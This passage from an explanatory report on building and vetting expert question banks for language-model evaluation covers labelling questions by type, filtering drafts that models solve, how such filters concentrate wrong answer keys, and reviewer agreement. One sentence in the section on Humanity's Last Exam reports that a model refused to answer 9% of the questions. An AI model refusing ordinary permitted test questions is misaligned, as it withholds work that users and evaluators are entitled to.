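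| Ríos-García and colleagues | Mental process | Knowledge | Reasoning | Reasoning |
| Bloom's taxonomy | Mental process | Remember | Apply | Understand or analyse |

Only PetroBench and Bloom's taxonomy separate knowledge, calculation and reasoning. For a bank of calculations and short answers, sorting questions by task is probably the most practical approach, because it doesn't require guessing how the solver thought.

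### The same question can be recall or reasoning

The work needed to answer a question depends on who answers it. A student who has never seen the formula for Lloyd's mirror has to derive it from the geometry, while one who learned it last week only has to insert three numbers. A model may have seen the exercise with its solution, since Minami and colleagues took their questions from public course material. It may also recall the answer to the bright-or-dark question, because optics textbooks often mention the dark fringe at the edge of the mirror.

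Minami and colleagues give reasons to think that models were not just repeating stored answers. Most of the courses keep problems and solutions in separate files, the researchers edited the questions, and models scored about the same on a Japanese translation. The similar scores are weak evidence, though, because a model that learned a solution in English may well use it in Japanese.

Some tasks that people find trivial are laborious for models. In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025) asked models to count the carbon atoms in molecules written in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule's structure as a line of text. A chemist would hardly call this reasoning, but GPT-4o got only 4% of the questions right, while o3-mini, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, got 70% to 92%, depending on how much reasoning it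 was set to do. The models were also much better at finding the shortest path between two atoms when the molecule was in its standard, more familiar SMILES form than when the researchers had written it in an unusual order.

A type label is therefore meaningful only for a stated kind of solver. Another specialist can check a label such as "reasoning, for a graduate who knows the standard formulas". Whether a particular model reasons its way to the answer is a separate question, which researchers have tried to answer in several ways.

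### Removing questions that take little thought

Guo and colleagues wanted R-Bench to test only reasoning. The students who collected its questions left out those that relied on memory alone. The researchers then gave the rest to OpenAI's o1 model and dropped those on which it used fewer than 2,000 tokens for reasoning.

This filter partly addresses memorisation, because a model that has memorised an answer will probably not spend long on the question. But the threshold measures the effort of only one model, o1. A long routine calculation can pass, as can a badly worded question that keeps the model reasoning without progress, and a newer model may have memorised answers that o1 had to work out.

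To test the result, Guo and colleagues compared 30 text questions from R-Bench with 30 from MMLU, a general-knowledge bank. In 86% of the comparisons, experts judged that the R-Bench question needed more reasoning. o1 took an average of 98 seconds per R-Bench question and 13.5 per MMLU question. The experts' judgments are better evidence than these times, because the researchers had chosen the R-Bench questions partly for the amount of effort o1 spent on them.

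Another way to identify reasoning questions is to see whether models do better when they work step by step. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) cites earlier work in which working step by step made little difference on MMLU but a large one on its successor, MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro's developers took this as a sign that MMLU mostly tests knowledge.

However, thinking for longer may also help a model remember things. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *IsoSci*, tried to separate the two effects with 144 pairs of problems that take the same steps but require different knowledge. In one pair, the solver has to find the pressure of a gas (1 atmosphere) and the pH of a weak acid (2.9). Both problems require recalling a formula, inserting the values and computing the result. The researchers ran five comparisons, each between a model with explicit reasoning and a counterpart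 without it, all from 2025 or earlier. In 69 cases, the reasoning model solved at least one problem in a pair that its counterpart had missed. In 63 of those cases, it did so for only one of the two problems. Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helped the models retrieve knowledge, because better handling of the steps should have helped with both problems.

That conclusion is too strong for the data. The models gained on only about 5% of the problems, so gains on both problems in a pair would be rare whatever the cause. A model also could not gain on the second problem if its counterpart had already solved it. The researchers describe their figure as an upper bound.

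### Keeping the knowledge fixed

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *KLEAR*, instead kept the knowledge the same and changed what the solver has to do with it. They rate every question on two four-level scales, one for knowledge and one for application. The knowledge scale runs from K0 (nothing beyond the text of the question) to K3 (specialised professional knowledge).

| Level | What the solver has to do | Example, shortened from a Korean exam question |
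|---|---|---|
| A0 | Recall the fact that is the answer | How many judges does the Constitutional Court have? |
| A1 | Use a rule whose condition the question states | Who decides on custody if divorcing parents cannot agree? |
| A2 | Judge whether a rule fits the case | How can somebody with a very large bank deposit protect all of it? (By dividing it among several banks, since the guarantee has a limit per bank.) |
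| A3 | Decide which of several competing rules fits | Which historical system of government matches the view in this passage? |

Rating specialised knowledge and reasoning on separate scales works better than sorting questions into a single list of types, because a question can need one without the other. A question about an obscure statute can need specialised knowledge but no reasoning, while a puzzle about everyday life can need only reasoning.

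Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 label 7,340 questions from three Korean banks, and it classed 61.1% as A0, or pure recall. Three Korean models scored highest on A1 questions, averaging 88.5%, compared with 74.5% on A0, 75.1% on A2 and 60.0% on A3.

The labels are only moderately reliable. Two people who rated 60 of the questions chose the same application level for 57% of them. GPT-5.4 matched their choices 69% of the time when it had a worked solution and 45% when it didn't. The two people had no worked solutions, which would probably help human raters too.

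To compare application levels fairly, the researchers had GPT-5.5 list the facts and rules behind an existing question, then write new questions that used only those facts but required more application. With the list, 1.9% of the new questions needed outside knowledge, compared with 20.4% without it. Of 1,964 drafts, 287 were added to the bank after automatic checks, human review and some rewriting.

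For 30 of the original questions, the bank has new versions at both A2 and A3. None of the eight models tested did better on A3 than on A2. Qwen3.5, for example, fell from 76.7% on A2 to 58.3% on A3. The sample is small and all eight models answered the same questions, so a few unusually hard ones could explain part of the drop.

The researchers then gave the models some of the underlying facts with each of the 287 questions. Seven of the eight models now got at least 83% of the A2 questions right, but on A3 the scores stayed between 63% and 94%. Adding statements about how the rules fit together raised every model's A3 score by 3 to 15 points. This is good evidence that models can have the relevant knowledge and still misapply it.

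It is harder to tell from a single wrong answer whether a model lacked the knowledge or misapplied it. GPT-5.4 read the models' reasoning on the original exam questions and sorted their mistakes into failures of knowledge and failures of application. When two models received the missing knowledge, they corrected 91% and 85% of the answers in which they had misremembered a fact, but also 76% and 79% of those in which they had supposedly known the rule and misjudged when it applies.

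### Testing one skill at a time

Chemistry questions often combine several skills, so a score on them does not show which skill was missing. *ChemInsight* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses six ability labels to describe 203 hard questions, mostly in organic chemistry. A question can have more than one label. The abilities include recognising a reaction's type, working out a product's structure, and calculating or counting.

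Hu and colleagues added 50 short questions that each test one basic skill, such as writing a compound's SMILES code or predicting one of its properties. Models that reason before answering got about 90% of the property questions right. Across all ten models, accuracy ranged from 45% to 79% for converting a common name to the systematic chemical name, and from 29% to 57% for converting it to SMILES. A model that fails a hard question about a reaction may therefore understand the chemistry but be unable to write down the product. The researchers consider this the main weakness of the models they tested, most of which date from 2025.

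The six labels on the hard questions are less informative than the separate short ones. In the published examples, questions that ask for a product's structure have both of the first two labels. Each of the ten models scored almost the same on both abilities, so the results don't show whether they are separate skills. Calculation questions account for only 17 of the 262 points in the bank, so Gemini 3 Pro's 54.8% on them, compared with 27.8% overall, is weak evidence that calculation is a strength.

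The labels seem to show differences between models. GPT-5 scored 45.0% on reasoning from structure to properties, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro's 39.6%, but only 7.6% on recognising reaction types, where Gemini scored 21.7%. But questions on the two abilities also tend to require different answer formats. In the published examples, the questions with the reaction label require SMILES, while the one with the property label requires an explanation in words. GPT-5's low score on reaction types may therefore only mean that it is worse at writing SMILES. An organiser who wants to compare abilities should use the same answer format for all.

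### Do models have different strengths by type?

Models that are good at one type of question are usually good at the others. In 2025, Minami and colleagues found no notable differences in how models performed across QuantumBench's three types, and GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting led in all of them. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that a single underlying factor, which the paper interprets as general capability, accounted for 75% of the variation.

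Paquin and Jain looked for separate abilities within MMLU, using the answers of 1,000 openly available models. They separated science and mathematics questions from the rest, assuming that the first group needs more reasoning. They admit the division is rough, since college biology needs a lot of recall and formal logic falls in the second group. The models' estimated abilities on the two groups correlated at 0.965. The models ranged from 3 million to over 180 billion parameters, and such a wide range raises the correlation.

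Even a small difference can matter to someone choosing a model. About 11 of the 50 best models for science and mathematics were not in the top 50 by overall score.

Larger models may gain more in some abilities than in others. *AI Cartography* (2026) found that they did better on MMLU-Pro than their general performance would predict, but had hardly any such extra advantage on GPQA and BBH. The paper classes MMLU-Pro as a knowledge test and the other two as reasoning tests, so it interprets this result as knowledge growing with size while complex reasoning does not. But step-by-step work helps a great deal on MMLU-Pro, and GPQA's graduate-level science questions require plenty of knowledge. Labels for whole benchmarks can mislead in other ways too. *Benchmark Profiling* (2025) found that success on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, depended only modestly on deduction.

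The clearest difference between two strong models comes from KLEAR, whose A2 and A3 questions share a format and a pool of exam material. On the 78 A2 questions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 92.3% and GPT-6.1 Sol 91.0%, a difference of one question. On the 209 A3 questions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 81.8% and GPT-6.1 Sol 92.3%, a gap of about three standard errors if the questions are independent.

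## What happens when only questions that models fail are kept?

Organisers can use models' results to choose questions as well as to label them. A model filter admits a question only if current models mostly or always fail it. This keeps easy questions out of the bank with little effort. But it also lets through a disproportionate number of questions with wrong answer keys, and it ties the bank's difficulty to the models available when the questions were filtered.

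### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

Phan and colleagues had several models attempt each draft before it could reach a human reviewer. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 tried the questions with images, and o1-mini and o1-preview joined them for text-only questions. GPT-4o also served as the LLM judge that compared the answers with the key. A question with a short exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess. (The main text of the paper gives a slightly different rule for multiple choice: the models had to do worse on average than random guessing.)

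The Center for AI Safety, the company Scale AI and the contributors published a later version of the paper in *Nature* as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). This version shows how many questions remained at each stage.

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to defeat the models | Over 70,000 | |
| Submissions sent to human reviewers | About 13,000 | 19% |
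| Candidates after expert review and revision | 6,000 | 46% |
| Public bank | 2,500 | 42% |

Some of the other candidates went into a private test set. There were probably far fewer than 70,000 different drafts, because an author could change a question and try again.

In the first round of human review, reviewers with graduate degrees picked submissions in their own field, scored them from 0 (discard) to 5 (top-notch) and sent comments to the question writers. Each question received one to three reviews. According to the instructions, each question would take an estimated three to five minutes, and reviewers didn't have to check an answer if that would take longer than five minutes.

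A question could pass the filter without being hard. The automatic comparison sometimes rejected a correct answer, so reviewers also had to confirm that the models had really failed. They fixed badly typeset formulas too, since models often answered correctly once the formulas were legible.

For the second round, the organisers chose the most thorough reviewers from the first. These reviewers could see the earlier comments when they scored each question again. Their scale had a separate grade for easy questions that models had got wrong, including those that were hard for the models only because they had no calculator and could not run code. The organisers then gave final approval.

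After the release, the organisers invited the public to report errors, and they checked every report. They recruited students from leading US universities to solve a sample of questions in full. They also looked for questions that models could answer only with a search tool, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online. They used thousands of late submissions to create a second private test set.

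### Leipzig's softer rule

Stump and colleagues accepted a question if at most three of their five models solved it. None of the models solved 41 of the 100 final questions, and at least one model solved each of the other 59. Only those 41 would have met the Humanity's Last Exam rule for exact-answer questions, which requires every model to fail, although contributors would probably have made some of the other 59 harder to get them accepted.

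Because the rule let in questions that some models could solve, the bank could rank models from the start. The five models' scores ranged from 6 for Grok 4.3 to 44 for GPT-5.5. On Humanity's Last Exam, the four image-reading models used to filter questions scored between 2.7% and 8.0%. The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 4.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 4.6% was smaller than the margin of error. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

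The softer rule also keeps questions whose answer keys a model has confirmed by reaching the same answer. Leipzig had 59 of these at the start, and a strict filter would have removed them. If five of the 100 Leipzig keys had been wrong, nearly all five would have been among the 41 unsolved questions, so about 12% of the keys in that group would have been wrong.

### Why organisers use a filter

The main reason to keep only questions that models fail is to leave room for progress. Leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU when Phan and colleagues began building their question bank, so better models could gain only a few more points. A bank on which models first score near zero can measure improvement for much longer.

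A filter also gives authors immediate feedback. Specialists tend to judge difficulty by human standards, and about four in five attempts to write a question that would stump the models failed for Humanity's Last Exam. Some of those attempts were probably quick experiments, but other failures must have surprised the authors. An author who sees the models' answers within minutes can repair the question or drop it. When a model chose the right option for a bad reason, the exam's organisers encouraged the author to change details such as the number of options.

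The third benefit is that specialists spend less time on unsuitable drafts. About 57,000 attempts never reached a reviewer. At four minutes each, reading them all once would have taken about 3,800 hours.

### How the filter concentrates errors

Suppose contributors write 1,000 drafts, and 50 of them (5%) have a wrong answer key. The models solve 80% of the 950 sound drafts, so the filter removes 760 and keeps 190. It also keeps the 50 faulty drafts, because a model's answer, right or wrong, is unlikely to match a wrong key. The bank now has 240 questions, and 50 of them (about 21%) are faulty.

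In general, if a share $e$ of the drafts has a wrong key and the models solve a share $a$ of the sound ones, the faulty share after filtering is

$$\frac{e}{e+(1-e)(1-a)}$$

The next table applies the formula to three starting error rates.

| Sound drafts that models solve | 1% of drafts faulty | 5% of drafts faulty | 10% of drafts faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 50% | 2% | 10% | 18% |
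| 80% | 5% | 21% | 36% |
| 90% | 9% | 34% | 53% |
| 95% | 17% | 51% | 69% |
| 99% | 50% | 84% | 92% |

As models improve, they answer more of the sound draft questions correctly, so keeping only the questions they fail leaves a bank with a larger share of flawed ones. Question writers can respond with harder questions, but they are more likely to make mistakes in those.

If the 70,000 attempts to submit questions to Humanity's Last Exam were all separate drafts and 5% had wrong answer keys, 3,500 (27%) of the 13,000 submissions that reached reviewers would have been faulty. Nobody knows what share of the drafts actually had wrong keys. Repeated attempts could make the problem worse, because an author who keeps rewriting a question until every model fails may stop at a version that contains a mistake.

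The formula assumes that models never match a wrong answer key, but they sometimes do. They may guess it from a few options, make the same mistake as the author, or have learned the same error from a published source. If only 60% of the faulty drafts passed the filter, the 21% in the example would fall to 14%.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that programs called classifiers sort into 1,000 categories. People who relabelled its 50,000 validation images judged 11.1% of the original labels to be wrong. When Guo kept only the images that one classifier, ResNet-50, had misclassified, a quarter remained, and 28% of those had wrong labels. When Guo kept only the images that all 66 classifiers in a larger group had misclassified, 1,892 remained, and 61% of those with a clear verdict had wrong labels. Only 11% were correctly labelled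 pictures of a single object, which is what the maker of a hard test would want.

The figures for ResNet-50 also allow a rough check of the formula. The classifier got about 80% of the correctly labelled images right, so the formula predicts that 38% of the remaining labels would be wrong. The actual share was lower because ResNet-50's answers matched about a third of the wrong labels, probably in part because it had been trained on images with similar mistakes. Such matches should be less common for a written question whose answer is a long number, so the simple formula may be more accurate there. Guo also cites some evidence from text, earlier work in which filters on language tests tended to keep the examples that human annotators disagreed about.

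### What can review undo?

Reviewers have to catch a large share of the faulty questions to bring the error rate back to its original level. In the example with 240 questions, they would have to find 40 of the 50 faulty ones to return to 5%, leaving 10 faulty questions out of 200. The required share always equals $a$, the share of sound drafts that the filter removed. If reviewers find only half of the faulty questions, 25 of the remaining 215 are faulty, or 12%.

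Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam had at most five minutes per question, so they are unlikely to have caught 80% of the errors in graduate-level questions. In five minutes, a reviewer can see that a question is vague or that an answer has the wrong form, but often can't tell that a derivation is wrong. Students tested the answer keys better by attempting full solutions after the release, but the bank was already in use by then. Even after corrections, experts disputed about 15% of the public answers.

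Human review had very different results in two image collections. ImageNet-A consists of web photographs filtered with ResNet-50, from which people then selected clear pictures of single objects. Guo estimates that 10% of its labels are wrong, about the same as in ImageNet. When Guo applied the filter alone to ImageNet's photographs, 24% of the remaining labels were wrong. ImageNet-Hard used a much stricter filter. Human review removed 2,280 images with debatable labels, but 32% of the images taken from ImageNet still have no correct label. The collections also differ in their sources, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of review. But it suggests that careful selection can offset the higher error rate that a mild filter produces, and that removing the obvious problems is not enough after a strict one.

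Because errors are concentrated among the questions that all models fail, those questions are also good ones to check first. In Guo's data, the images that every classifier got wrong contained about as many label errors as those selected by ranking images by the classifiers' confidence in the label, a common way to search for mistakes.

### Hard for the models of one date

Humanity's Last Exam was hard for the models of late 2024, when its questions were filtered. In early 2025, o1 scored 8.0%. The *Nature* version lists GPT-5 at 25.3%. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 53%, although it refused to answer 9% of the questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

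The rise from 8% to 74.2% overstates how much models improved. The early models had no tools. Developers of later models could also see the public questions and answers, which is why *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* separately lists models released after the questions were published. o1's score was low partly because the organisers had removed most of the questions it could answer.

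On the Leipzig questions, the best single-attempt result rose from 44 to 91 out of 100 between May and September 2026, but Stump and colleagues allowed web search and code execution only in the September runs. A fairer comparison is between GPT-5.5 in May and GPT-5.6 Sol at the same effort setting without code execution. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 questions, and the increase from 44 to 68 is about half of the total rise. This comparison is still inexact because GPT-5.6 Sol could search the web.

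In September, with one attempt per question, the models between them solved 96 of the questions. A strict filter would then have kept four questions, compared with 41 in May. Stump and colleagues conclude that exercises based on published research have reached their limit as a test of the best models. The exercises remain informative about other models, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, which solved 41.

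Organisers can rerun the filter with newer models and replace the questions those models solve, but then scores from different editions are not comparable. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead adjust existing questions in *MorphoBench*. They object that Humanity's Last Exam contains many simple questions and tests of obscure facts, which a filter will admit as readily as hard reasoning problems. Their bank has 1,307 questions, some of them from Humanity's Last Exam. An easier version adds helpful hints, and a harder one adds hints that complicate the reasoning. GPT-5 scored 52% on the easier version, 45% on the original and 38% on the harder one.

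Rewriting a question, for example by adding a misleading hint, is an easy way to make it harder. However, a misleading hint tests whether a model can ignore bad advice as well as whether it knows the subject, and every rewrite can introduce a mistake.

### The disadvantage to the filter models

Filtering lowers the scores of the models that organisers filter with. Suppose models A and B each solve 50 of 100 sound draft questions, including 40 that both solve. If the organisers filter with A alone, they keep the 50 drafts that A failed. B solved ten of these, so it scores 20% and A scores zero, although the two scored the same on the full set.

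In practice, a model used to filter questions usually scores a little above zero when it retries the ones that were kept, because some of its failures were bad luck and a multiple-choice question may have been kept even though the model got it right. The Leipzig results fit this explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 questions in the runs that decided admission, but averaged 20 when an outside company, Surge AI, repeated the test 20 times. GPT-5.5 went from 44 to 52 and Claude Opus 4.7 from 13 to 15. Differences in how Surge AI ran the models could also have contributed to the increases.

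It is hard to say how much the filter distorted the ranking on Humanity's Last Exam. On the text-only questions, o3-mini scored 13.4% and o1 scored 7.8%, and only o1 had been used in the filter. But o3-mini's lead came largely from mathematics, where it scored 18.6% to o1's 7.4%, and it trailed o1 in the humanities, 5.2% to 8.8%. This looks more like a difference in ability than a filter penalty that lowered o1's scores equally in every subject. Grok 2, which was also not used in the filter, scored only 3.2%.

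The number of questions that survive depends on which model does the filtering, but not always predictably. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports on AFLite, a procedure that uses a language model to find and remove easy test examples. On two of four language tests, stronger models left fewer examples. On the other two, the number did not vary consistently with the model's strength, apart from the weakest model.

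### When is a filter worth using?

A strict filter makes sense for a bank whose only purpose is to show when models can do something new. It suits questions with long, unguessable answers, if specialists have time to solve in full each question that passes. The filter puts the models used for it at a disadvantage. Using models from several developers spreads that disadvantage, and organisers should leave those models out of the ranking or flag their scores.

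Keeping only questions that models fail is a poor way to measure how well models know a field. The filter removes most of the simple questions, which are needed to test whether a model is reliable at routine work. It also changes the balance of sub-disciplines set in the blueprint, because those that models know well lose more questions. If models solve 80% of the questions an engineer drafts and the bank keeps only the rest, a score near zero is almost no guide to how often the models would help that engineer.

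For such a bank, organisers can run the models on every draft and store the results without rejecting anything automatically. Authors still get feedback, and reviewers know which questions to check first. If the bank has too many easy questions, organisers can cap the number of easy ones in each sub-discipline. They should also publish how many drafts the models solved, because readers cannot otherwise tell how severe the selection was.

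## How are questions checked before release?

A question can have a wrong answer key, a missing assumption, a second correct option or a topic that doesn't belong in the bank. No single check catches all of these problems. The table lists five checks in the order organisers would normally apply them.

| Check | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The author writes out a solution | Slips in arithmetic, gaps in the argument | Assumptions the author makes without noticing |
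| A second expert solves the question without seeing the key | Wrong keys, ambiguous wording, missing values | Mistakes that both experts make |
| A reviewer reads the question with its key and solution | Unsupported steps, distractors that are also correct, wrong labels | Errors in a plausible solution |
| A reviewer scores clarity and relevance | Vague, trivial or off-topic questions | Wrong keys |
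| Non-specialists try the question | Answers that people can guess or look up without knowing the field | Wrong keys, because a failure looks like difficulty |

For the last check, organisers might ask historians to answer chemistry questions using a search engine. If the historians do nearly as well as chemists, the questions hardly test expertise in chemistry. A bank that measures routine knowledge can still keep some of these questions, because many basic facts are easy to look up.

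### Solving a question without the key

In the invented fog-bell question, a hovercraft approaches a bell and the pilot hears the rings 9.09 seconds apart. If the author had mistakenly used the formula for a moving bell, the answer key would be 9.00. That formula is standard and the arithmetic would be right, so a reviewer who read the solution could easily approve it. A second expert who worked from the question alone would probably get 9.09, and would then have to work out with the author which answer was wrong.

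This check revealed many problems in *AgentVidBench* (2026), a bank of 100 questions about videos, each with 26 options. For each question, two people who hadn't written it chose an answer without seeing the key. They flagged 22 questions because their answer differed from the key or they found the wording unclear. The team reworded 23 questions, replaced one and corrected seven keys that would have lowered a perfect model's score by seven points.

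For *ChemExplain* (2026), eight chemists answered 600 questions before they saw the evidence from the source papers. At least five of them chose the keyed answer on 94.0% of the questions. The other 36 or so may simply be hard, but they are the obvious ones to recheck.

### Two documented review procedures

Ríos-García and colleagues borrowed their procedure from software development. The expert responsible for each subject wrote its questions and submitted them as a pull request, a proposed change to a shared set of files. Two other experts independently checked every question against six criteria:

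- Correctness: the answer is verifiably right, and the distractors are plausible but wrong. Reviewers redo any calculation.
- Clarity: the question has one meaning, uses consistent notation and spells out acronyms.
- Originality: nobody can easily find the question online or in a standard textbook.
- Scope: the question tests the subject rather than the ability to follow instructions.
- Difficulty and diversity: the question challenges an expert, and the set as a whole covers the subject's tasks.
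- Format: the labels and the file structure are right.

If a question failed, the reviewers requested changes and assessed the new version. Approved questions went through a final review before they were added to the bank.

Some faults got through anyway. One of the published examples asks which method "combines predictions by averaging" and offers bagging, boosting, stacking and random forest. Bagging is the textbook answer, but a random forest also averages its trees' predictions, so both are defensible. Another example asks which settings affect accuracy when calculating how strongly molecules stick to a surface. It has nine options, at least three of them correct, but the format allows at most six options and only one correct answer. A reviewer who tried to argue for each supposedly wrong option would probably have noticed both problems.

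Hao and colleagues had far more questions to check for BizCompass, because language models had written thousands of candidates from journal articles, textbooks and business documents. They recruited 40 specialists for the questions on business knowledge and 30 practitioners for those on business tasks. At least two experts scored each question independently. The experts discussed any question with conflicting decisions or low scores, and the team discarded it if they still disagreed after two rounds.

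The specialist and practitioner panels both scored clarity. The specialists also scored how central the concept is to the discipline, how well the question represents the field and how much thinking it requires. The practitioners also scored realism, relevance to the job and difficulty. None of these criteria measures whether the answer is right. Accuracy depends mostly on an earlier step, in which a model copied the passage that answers each question from the source. After a model rewrites the question, even a correct passage may not answer it.

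The workload also left little time for checking. Each specialist reviewed about 400 questions in two weeks, and each practitioner about 600. A specialist who did nothing else for ten eight-hour days would have had about 12 minutes per question, and a practitioner about 8.

*BABE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler procedure for a biology bank. A panel of senior experts checked every question for relevance and correctness, sent faulty ones back to their writers and reviewed the revised versions. Unlike the BizCompass panels, these reviewers explicitly had to check the answer. But the paper uses the relevance label "strong correlation" inconsistently, in one part for a question that tests a central idea of its source and in another for a question that depends on the answer to the previous one.

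### Why do reviewers miss errors?

A reviewer who can see the answer tends to look for reasons why it is right. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes faults that survive repeated checks to two habits of mind: people who have solved a problem one way find it hard to see alternatives, and people who know something find it hard to imagine not knowing it. The paper is about the makers of test tasks, but these habits probably have much the same effect on a reviewer who reads the solution first.

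Language models have a similar bias. According to *Do Before You Judge* (2025), models that judge answers are better at recognising right ones than wrong ones. Solving the question first helped them spot wrong answers, but it made them more likely to reject a correct answer when their own solution was wrong. The same can happen to people, so reviewers who disagree with the answer key should discuss the question before deciding that the key is wrong.

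A second problem is that few people know the subfield a question comes from. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports a review of only 56 of the 70 challenges in CritPt, a bank of research-level physics problems, because not enough experts in the right subfields could be found. An expert from a neighbouring field can judge the wording but may have to trust the question's author on the physics.

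Time also limits how thoroughly reviewers can check questions. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, according to Epoch AI, whereas reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam had about five minutes per question. Solving 300 questions at three hours each would take reviewers 900 hours, or roughly half a working year for one person. An organiser without that much reviewer time could have experts solve a random sample of questions without the answer key, plus all those that models get wrong.

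### Reviewer agreement and Cohen's kappa

Two reviewers may agree on most questions simply because they both accept nearly everything. Suppose they judge 100 questions as follows.

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 83 | 7 | 90 |
| A rejects | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 86 questions. But if each had accepted 90% of the questions at random, they would have agreed on $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1$, or 82%. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance, Cohen's kappa is

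$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.86 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.22$$

This kappa is low, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, because the two reviewers rarely rejected the same question. Of the 17 questions that at least one of them rejected, both rejected only three.

Published figures for agreement between experts vary widely. For *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), a bank on the mathematics of wireless communication, experts agreed 64.1% of the time on whether a question scored below 3, with a kappa of only 0.164. For *InsClaimBench* (2026), pairs of insurance experts who judged the same claims without seeing the reference answers agreed on about 91% of their judgments, with a kappa of 0.81 to 0.82. The insurance experts could apply written rules to a claim file, while scoring overall quality depends much more on personal judgment.

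Agreement between reviewers also depends on the criterion. In *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine*, three experts reviewed 85 exam questions. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.751 on whether a question was worded negatively, 0.235 on whether its options were too long or complex, and 0.117 on its level in Bloom's taxonomy. A rubric is more reliable when its criteria refer to things reviewers can point to in the text.

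Two reviewers who overlook the same error still agree, so a high kappa doesn't show that they are right. Organisers can estimate how many errors reviewers miss by planting a few wrong answer keys among the real questions and counting how many the reviewers find.

### Faults of wording and format

Teachers have studied badly written exam questions for decades, and *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of 19 rules from this research. Under these rules, a multiple-choice question should be clear and have one right answer and plausible wrong answers. Numerical options should be in order, and "none of the above" shouldn't be one of the options. The grammar shouldn't give the answer away, as it does when a question ends in "an" and only one option begins with a vowel.

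Having two correct options is a more serious fault than having unsorted numbers, because it makes a question useless. *Detection of flawed multiple-choice questions in preclinical medical education* covers six years of exams, in which 0.6% of the questions needed correction, most often because they had several correct answers or a wrong answer key.

BenchMarker is a set of programs that check questions for contamination, shortcuts and writing errors. To detect contamination, it searches the web for a question with its answer, and a model judges whether the results contain the same item. To find shortcuts, three models see only the options, choose an answer and guess what the question was. The program reports a shortcut if they choose correctly but guess the wrong question. On TruthfulQA, a bank about common misconceptions, models could answer 83% of the questions from the options alone, but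 only 6% counted as shortcuts under this rule. The rule is lenient, because options that let a model reconstruct the question still make it much easier to answer. To find writing errors, a model checks each question against the 19 rules separately.

Balepur and colleagues compared the results with human judgments.

| Fault | Model | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | GPT-5 with Google search | 71% | 0.44 |
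| Shortcuts | GPT-5 | 82% | 0.61 |
| Writing errors in AI benchmarks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 0.53 |
| Writing errors in exams for students | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 0.33 |

The last row shows why percentage agreement can mislead. Because errors were rare on the student exams, a program that never reported one would have agreed with people 93% of the time, but its kappa would have been 0. The published figures imply that only about three in ten of Gemini's warnings on these exams were right. About two in three were right on the AI benchmarks, but the researchers had deliberately included many questions that a model had flagged as flawed.

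BenchMarker is therefore useful for finding questions that people should check, but not for deleting questions automatically. Models shouldn't repair questions unsupervised either. When Balepur and colleagues asked three models to fix the writing errors in TruthfulQA questions, the share with at least two errors fell from 97% to 64–68%, but 56–68% of the rewritten questions had a new error.

### How well do models review questions?

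Khudov (2026) describes in unusual detail the automatic review of *OenoBench*, a bank of questions about wine. Language models wrote most of the questions from facts with a known source. Nine automatic checks, some using language models and others simple programs, then examined 3,670 candidate questions for about $76. To calibrate the checks, three people with wine qualifications rated 50 questions, and any check whose agreement with their ratings fell below a kappa of 0.6 became advisory.

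The checks led to the removal of 341 questions. But when 16 model configurations were later tested, all of them failed the same 97 questions. A follow-up review found that 54 of these were defective, with wrong answer keys, duplicate options or options that were all correct. Those 54 make up 1.6% of the questions that had passed the checks. The true share of defective questions is probably higher, because the review covered only questions that every configuration had failed.

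One check also appeared to raise many false alarms. A panel of three models judged whether somebody could answer each question without the source. The panel flagged about 83% of the calibration questions as answerable this way, while the human figure was about 12%, which gave a kappa of 0.007. (With four options, guessing would get 25% right, so the 12% probably counts only questions that the person felt able to answer.) But the tested models scored about 33 points higher on the flagged questions, so the panel apparently judged models' knowledge fairly well despite judging people's poorly.

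Researchers can measure how many errors a model misses by planting some. They have mostly done this with scientific papers, so the results are only a rough guide to how well models find errors in questions. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the three best systems found between 57% and 73% of the subtlest errors, while two small specialised reviewers found less than 5% of even the blatant ones.

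Some planted errors may not be real errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) checked 40 of its planted errors by hand and judged that only 33 were clearly errors. Its test also measured only how many errors the systems found, so a system that flagged everything could have scored well.

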